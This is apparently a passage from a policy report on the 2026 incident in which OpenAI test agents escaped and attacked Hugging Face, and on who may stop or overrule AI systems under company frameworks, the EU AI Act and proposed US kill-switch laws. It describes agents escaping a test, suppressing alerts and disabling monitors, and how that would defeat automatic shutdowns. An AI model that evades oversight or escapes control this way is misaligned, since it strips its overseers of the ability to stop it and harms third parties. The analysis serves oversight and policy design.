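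OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible but flattering, because the company had improved the monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and the next one may look different. Detection alone would not have been enough, since an alert reached people on 27 June and the test continued.

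The 30-minute rule is more relevant to that decision. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. Responders then have another 30 minutes to prove the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A stop could therefore take an hour, which is long enough for an agent to copy files but much shorter than an attack that lasted more than two days.

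The rule also reverses the burden of proof. The staff on 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real, so under the new rule they could not have called the alert false and would have had to pause the test. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the system had rated the June alert lower, the rule would not have required a pause.

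Paging three teams at once makes it less likely that one team will lack a fact another team has. But it also recreates the situation in which the engineer, the analyst and the researcher all received the same alert and left the agent running. OpenAI says "those teams" must pause the activity but doesn't say who acts if all three are awake and each expects another to do it. The deadline helps, because a responder can't treat a colleague's silence as a reason to let the test continue. Naming one team to act first, with the other two as backups, would help more.

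Automatic stopping would deal with diffusion most directly. Like the timer on a lone missile crew's vote, it makes something happen when nobody acts, and in this case the result is safe. OpenAI says it is working on a system that ends a test if the people it pages don't respond within a short time, and that it eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. The first system would protect against people being asleep or waiting for each other, but not against people responding promptly and making the wrong decision, as the staff on 27 June seem to have done.

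An automatic stop also depends on the monitor that triggers it. Boone (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent can switch off the monitor, it can prevent both the page to staff and the automatic stop meant to back them up. That would be a common-cause failure, and the two safeguards would provide little more protection than one. A separate system that stops the test when the monitor stops reporting would be harder to defeat this way.

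Rules about who can approve a restart may matter as much as rules about stopping. OpenAI interrupted the agents on 5 July when it took the service offline, but it let testing resume before anyone had put together what different staff knew. Requiring approval from both a security engineer and a researcher who had examined the agents' behaviour would have combined their knowledge before testing resumed. OpenAI has promised to settle who approves restarts but did not say in August who that would be.

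OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while staff strengthened and tested the research environment and extended the monitoring. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August. The pause did not address shared responsibility. It shows that the company's leaders will stop valuable work for the sake of safety, though they did so only after a public attack. The attack was not the only reason. OpenAI had separately found signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Fortune reported.

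### Who has answered for it

OpenAI wrote in its blog post that the incident should never have happened. It did not name anyone involved in the decisions or mention any disciplinary action in either the post or the technical report. That may be fair to the on-call staff, who at least investigated what they saw, but it also protects whoever approved the restart.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack and sued on 16 November 2026. The defendants in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to a hundred parties not yet named. Bonta accuses them of breaking state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models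 it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Boone reports that Bonta wants civil penalties and a court order requiring the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

In Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator and not the company. California has brought a civil case against OpenAI and not against individual responders. This partly avoids the problem of many hands, because the state doesn't have to decide whether a particular responder was at fault. It may still have to show what people knew. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, and only someone who has seen a sign can ignore it. The responders saw one on 27 June, but the leaders of the July response say they did not know about the message board. If the case goes to trial, the two sides may argue over whether one team's knowledge counts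 as the company's when the people in charge did not share it.

Bonta and the technical report disagree about how OpenAI found out. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and OpenAI then informed Hugging Face. Bonta's version suggests that OpenAI's monitoring failed completely, while the report's version suggests that it worked, but a week late.

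Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court has yet ruled on his accusations.

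Congress has had less success in getting answers. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer, Fortune reported in September. He promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November, which they did. Hearings could fill some gaps in OpenAI's account, such as who received the advice of 27 June. Members of Congress have also proposed new shutdown laws in response to the attack.

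The only people known to have lost their jobs at OpenAI in a dispute over safety since July are three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they say the company dismissed them in October on pretexts, to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Nobody has suggested they were responsible for the decisions in June and July. Their former colleagues may not know which account is true, but anyone who believes the researchers has a new reason to hesitate before warning executives again.

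## Who may release, stop or overrule an AI system: company policies and laws

The leading AI developers have published rules on who may release a model, but those rules are much vaguer about who may stop one. OpenAI tried to fill this gap in its own rules in August 2026, when it promised to specify who can stop or restart a test. Lawmakers have concentrated on stopping systems. Several want to require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and one bill would let a US cabinet member order a shutdown.

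### Who decides to release a model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework for judging whether a model is safe enough to release. Staff test the model and report what they find, and somebody more senior decides. The versions published in 2025 differ in who makes that decision.

| | Anthropic (May 2025) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
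| Who advises | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | One or more internal councils |
| Who can reverse the decision | Not specified | The board | Not specified |
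| Who hears about it | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before release | The board's safety committee, which can demand reports | Governments, in some cases of serious unresolved risk |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member who is responsible for ensuring that the company follows its safety policy. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The officer can block a release if both must approve it, but is only an adviser if the chief executive's decision prevails. Anthropic must tell the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors, about the decision, but doesn't need the Trust's approval.

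OpenAI's framework is clearer about who answers for a release. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designated deputy decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The advisers have no veto, but the board can reverse the decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent could halt a release. The committee can use that veto only if it learns of the danger in time. If the board learns of a danger after a release, it can withdraw the model from OpenAI's own servers, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

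Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. Its February 2025 framework names three councils without specifying which will review a particular case. Several councils may catch more problems than one executive, but each could also assume that another has reviewed the case. If a council votes and no single member could have changed the result, then by the logicians' test nobody would be responsible for a bad release.

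Companies revise these frameworks often. Google DeepMind published a new version in September 2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and weakened its earlier promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models.

### Who may stop a run

None of the three 2025 frameworks gives an engineer acting alone the right to halt a training run or test because it looks dangerous. Engineers surely can do it in practice, since they routinely stop runs for technical faults, but they lack stop authority and an assurance that nobody will punish them for a reasonable mistake. US offshore rules give oil workers both the authority and the protection.

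Anthropic's 2025 policy came closest to dealing with the problem. The company promised to prepare and rehearse procedures for pausing training and for restricting access to a released model in an emergency. Staff could also report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to tell the board promptly about serious ones, but training would continue while a report was investigated.

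OpenAI's 30-minute rule goes further by making a pause the default after the most severe alerts. After less severe alerts, a responder who wants to stop a test still has to work out whether they have the authority to do so.

A company could close this gap by letting anyone on call pause a run and requiring senior approval only to restart it. This would be a small extension of the frameworks, which already require senior approval for a release.

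### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human supervision of high-risk systems in use, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for credit. The provider must design the system so that supervisors can override it in a particular case, by deciding not to use it or by disregarding or reversing its output. Supervisors must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

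Under the EU AI Act, one overseer is enough for most high-risk systems. For example, a recruiter who distrusts an AI system's ranking of candidates can ignore it without a second recruiter's agreement. The deployer must give its overseers the necessary competence, training and authority, but Article 14 doesn't expressly let them use the stop button without asking a manager. A company could formally comply by installing the button while making staff afraid to press it.

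Under the Act, a deployer with reason to think that a system presents a serious risk must also suspend its use and inform the provider and the national authority. This duty falls on the organisation, which still has to decide which employee carries it out.

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by features such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the right competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

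Under this rule, wrongly rejecting a match is usually safer than wrongly confirming one. Suppose each of the two verifiers wrongly confirms one in ten false matches and wrongly rejects one in twenty true matches. If they judge independently, together they will confirm only one in a hundred false matches but reject nearly one in ten true ones. The extra rejections are reasonable when a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest.

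How much protection the rule gives depends on what "separately" means. The Act doesn't clearly forbid showing the second person the first person's answer. In the simulated chemical plant, second checkers who could see a reliable partner's verdicts checked much less. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. The explanatory text at the start of the Act suggests that it may be enough for the system to record their separate verifications automatically. However, the system's logs must identify who verified each match, which makes individual feedback possible. Such feedback restored people's effort in the Berlin experiments.

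The EU's two-person requirement doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police may have good reason to act fast when a camera seems to have found an armed suspect. But in these same areas, a false match can lead to someone being wrongly detained, so the exception could remove the second check where it is most needed.

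Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification. They agreed to postpone it to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

Even then, Article 14 would not have applied to the test that OpenAI's agents escaped from. The article covers high-risk systems in use, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market.

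### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US has no equivalent law, but Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed one in July 2026. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a system from running, cut off access for particular users or for everyone, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the detailed rules.

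The bill covers a system if its development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the current version of the bill also exempts open-weight models, which anybody can download and run.

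The government could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
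- a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by subverting a monitor, changing its safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights

Only the second category requires harm, so the government could act against a system that evades its monitors before it has hurt anyone. Without a harm requirement, the fourth category is also very broad, because AI agents often misread instructions and pursue something slightly different from what their operators wanted. Under the bill, the response should be proportionate to the incident, but the Homeland Security secretary would judge what is proportionate.

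To use the emergency power, the secretary would have to find that an incident has already occurred. In a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brad Carson, the president of a group that supports the bill, described it more broadly, as letting the government act when a system poses a "credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill uses that phrase in a list of things to consider when writing rules for companies.

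### Why the bill might have missed the Hugging Face attack

All four kinds of incident count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. The exclusion is sensible in principle, since companies should be free to provoke bad behaviour in tests, and treating every instance they provoke as an emergency would discourage them from testing.

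The bill covers systems that companies offer to others, but the attack that prompted it involved a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast. OpenAI's agents were using the model when they attacked Hugging Face during a structured test. Lieu's office nevertheless presents the attack as one of the problems the bill addresses.

OpenAI could therefore argue that the government would have had no power to intervene. The government could reply that a test is no longer controlled once the agents reach the internet, and that another company's servers were never part of it. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court might have to choose between these readings while the agents were still running. Congress could avoid the argument by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment.

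The reporting deadline is also long for this kind of emergency, since a company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the test on 19 July, so a report would have been due by 3 August. The company had shut down the last version of the model five days before that date, so a secretary who relied on these reports would have had no running version left to stop.

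### Consultation is not a veto

The Homeland Security secretary would decide through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, and "in consultation with" the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The Homeland Security secretary could order the shutdown even if the commerce secretary and the intelligence director both called the incident a false alarm.

Whether the other officials are consulted or hold a veto affects how many emergencies the government would stop. If each of the three officials independently recognised nine real emergencies out of ten, a rule requiring all three to agree would stop 73% of them, compared with 90% if one official decided alone. Consultation might improve on that 90%, because the intelligence director may know of a foreign attack and the commerce secretary may know which businesses depend on the system. Consultation might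 also cause delay, since the bill sets no time limit and makes no provision for an official who can't be reached.

Consultation also leaves little doubt about who is accountable. The secretary must send Congress a report explaining the finding behind each order. The law would not support a secretary who blamed the commerce secretary's doubts for their own hesitation.

The bill adds a person who can stop the system without taking that power away from anyone else. A company can always shut down its own model, and nothing in the bill lets the government keep a model running. Company and government would therefore operate under an any-one-can-act rule, and each would be a safeguard if the other failed. But each may wait for the other. A company that fears the cost of a shutdown may prefer to wait for an order it can blame, as the managers near Piper Alpha waited for word from somebody else. Officials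 may assume the company would have acted if the problem were serious.

### After the order

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The government must then verify this by an audit, inspection or other review. This outside check is one of the bill's better features, since it might have found the model version that OpenAI's staff missed in July.

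The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so the system stays off if the secretary does nothing. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days.

This sequence makes sense if a dangerous system is running, because a company could otherwise keep it running just by appealing. But it also makes a mistaken order more harmful. A company that uses its full 48 hours could wait a week for an answer from the same official who issued the order, and any hospital or bank that relied on the model would have to manage without it. The bill doesn't set an expiry date for an order or specify what evidence would justify a restart.

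Fines reach $2 million a day for breaking the law and $20 million a day for breaking its emergency provisions, including by defying an order. The government must first give the company notice and a chance for a hearing. The higher fine would be ruinous for a company that barely meets the bill's $500 million threshold, but a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model, or $20 million a day, could pay it out of that revenue. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the law, which is probably the more serious threat to the largest companies.

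The bill's penalties fall on companies rather than the people who make the decisions. The size of a fine would depend partly on how culpable the company was, what it did to comply, and whether it disclosed the breach itself. That may encourage companies to keep good records of who knew what, but the public might never see them because the bill exempts from freedom-of-information laws the non-public information that companies submit.

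Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it. His prospects may be better then, because House Democrats will control the House from January and elected him in November to their fourth-highest leadership post.

### Other proposals in Washington, California and Britain

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which appears to be S. 5417, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a shutdown switch, and would leave control of the switch with the companies. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence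 risks* (2026). Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected that as another delay.

Paul's objection blocked the shortcut, but the bill could still go through committee. The day before, however, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators thought none of the pending AI bills would advance.

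Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would give the government power over releases instead of shutdowns. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let federal officials block unsafe models. A model could then be released only if the company approved and the government did not object, which is close to an all-must-agree rule. Blocking a release is easier to justify than ordering a shutdown, because nobody depends on the model yet.

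California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has so far only asked for advice. On 18 September he ordered state officials to convene experts who would recommend changes to the law within two months (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). One proposal is to make companies build a kill switch for their most advanced models and have an independent organisation continually verify that it works. On 23 September he named four advisers, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political philosopher Rob Reich (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

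The advice was due by 18 November. A kill switch would still need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January, so a new governor will decide whether to sign it. The outside organisation would test the switch, which should make the company less likely to discover in an emergency that it doesn't work, but the proposal doesn't specify who could decide to use the switch.

California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Newsom also proposes expanding the definition to include incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

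A federal law could limit what California does. According to Broadband Breakfast, the original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have barred states from adding substantive obligations on audits and incident reporting. In November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline that would preserve state laws with stronger protections.

Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported in September that the British government had for now rejected calls for an AI shutdown switch. The quotation in the headline gives a reason: a British switch would do nothing about superintelligent systems built in the United States.

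The proposals answer Klaassen and Frazier's questions about who, what and when to very different degrees.

| Proposal | Who could use the power | On what | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security secretary, by ordering the company to act | Large commercial systems | After a covered incident | In a House committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Advanced models sold in the US | If humans lose control | Paul blocked fast passage on 16 September |
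| Draft Senate bill | Federal government | Releases of unsafe models | Before release | Under negotiation in September |
| California's kill switch | Undecided | The most advanced models | Undecided | Recommendations due by 18 November |
| British kill switch | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Government rejected the idea in September |

### Who controls the switches

An order to shut down an AI system is useful only if it reaches someone who can carry it out. Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe shutdown points at every level of the technology, from chips and power supplies to networks and software. A network operator, for example, might block one internet address or many at once. Each level can have several owners, and who needs to act depends on the incident.

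If a criminal is misusing a model through a company's public service, the company can cut off the account on its own. An agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge is harder to stop. It may be running on one firm's chips, in another firm's data centre, with passwords it stole from a third. Feldgoise and colleagues expect such a case to need a combination of broader measures and more coordination, which is when each owner is most likely to assume that another is handling it.

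The AI Kill Switch Act covers only part of this chain. Its orders go to the company that operates the system or builds it into its own service. That may include a cloud company that sells access to another company's model, but probably not the operator of the network that an escaped agent is using. OpenAI could have obeyed an order to stop its own tests, but not an order to switch off a copy running on a stranger's computer.

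Some companies and researchers hope to reduce the number of people who must cooperate to stop an AI system. Axios reports that MuleSoft's agent kill switch blocks the credentials an agent needs to reach its resources, so the agent loses access even if it keeps running. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence. Whoever issued the licences could stop an AI system by not renewing them, without finding every data centre.

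With licensed chips, AI systems would shut down if no one acted, much as happens under Lieu's bill when the secretary stays silent. The chips would also give the licensing body enormous power. A mistake by that body, or an attack on it, could halt systems that didn't need to be stopped, possibly including some run by hospitals.

Feldgoise and colleagues also ask how anyone would verify that an intervention had worked. When several owners each close one route, each can truthfully report success while the agent continues by a route nobody closed. Collecting their reports is therefore not enough, and one person needs to be responsible for confirming that the agent itself has stopped.

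### For and against a shutdown power in law

Supporters of a government power to stop AI systems mainly argue that it would work faster and cover more companies. The campaign group ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* notes that a developer who spots a serious problem in a rival's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to stop it. In an emergency, a regulator might also have to stop several companies at once, which no company can do, however well it organises its own staff.

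Lieu's office adds that the government already shuts systems down, but awkwardly, and points to the Commerce Department's use of export law against Anthropic's models in June. A statute could at least name the official, define the grounds and provide an appeal. This is a better argument for the bill than the favourable polling. The AI Policy Institute found that 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems, but that doesn't show whom voters would trust to do it.

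Paul mainly objects that an open-ended mandate would cover far more than the systems people worry about. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Lieu's thresholds largely address this concern, since few systems cost $100 million in computing power and earn $500 million a year. But prescription software that ran on one of those systems would stop when the system did. The bill accounts for this risk by directing the secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

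Others doubt that a switch would work when it mattered. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. This scenario is a fair test of any switch, although the article treats such scenarios as science fiction. People locked out of the servers would also lose any control that runs on them, so a company needs at least one way to stop the AI that the AI can't reach.

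A switch may also attract attackers, since anyone who stole the means to use it could shut down a model that thousands of businesses depended on. Lieu's bill limits this danger by keeping the technical controls with the companies, so an attacker who forged an order would still have to deceive the people carrying it out. This protection is a good reason to prefer his design to a button in a government office, even though his design is slower.

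The British objection is the hardest to answer, because no national law reaches systems in other countries or downloaded models that people run themselves. A domestic switch therefore can't be enough, but it could still be useful in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

### One decision-maker or several?

A single decision-maker is quicker because there is nobody to wait for. The volunteer's dilemma disappears when only one person can act, and investigators know whom to question afterwards. These advantages are greatest for a narrow stop, such as pausing one test, where the worst result of a mistake is lost work. They disappear if the person is asleep or has a strong interest in keeping the system running, like a chief executive facing a launch date or an engineer whose bonus depends on finishing the run.

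Shared authority protects against bad motives as well as bad judgement. A Homeland Security secretary with sole power to order a shutdown could use it, or threaten to use it, to punish a company that had offended the president. The broad definition of a loss of control would make a pretext easy to find. Under Lieu's bill, the company could appeal only to the same secretary, or to a court after the order had taken effect. Consulting two other officials who could not block the order would add little protection, particularly if all three served the same president.

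Requiring their consent in advance would fix that problem but make real emergencies harder to stop. Congress could instead let the secretary alone stop a system for, say, three days, after which the order would lapse unless the commerce secretary and the intelligence director both agreed to extend it or a court did. An any-one-can-act rule would apply during the first three days, when delay is most dangerous, and an all-must-agree rule would apply once there had been time to examine the evidence.

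Under this arrangement, an official who failed to respond would end the shutdown by default. An official who assumed that a colleague was dealing with the case could therefore allow a dangerous system to restart. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring each official to answer yes or no in writing before the deadline, and by sending any case without two answers straight to the court while the system stayed off.
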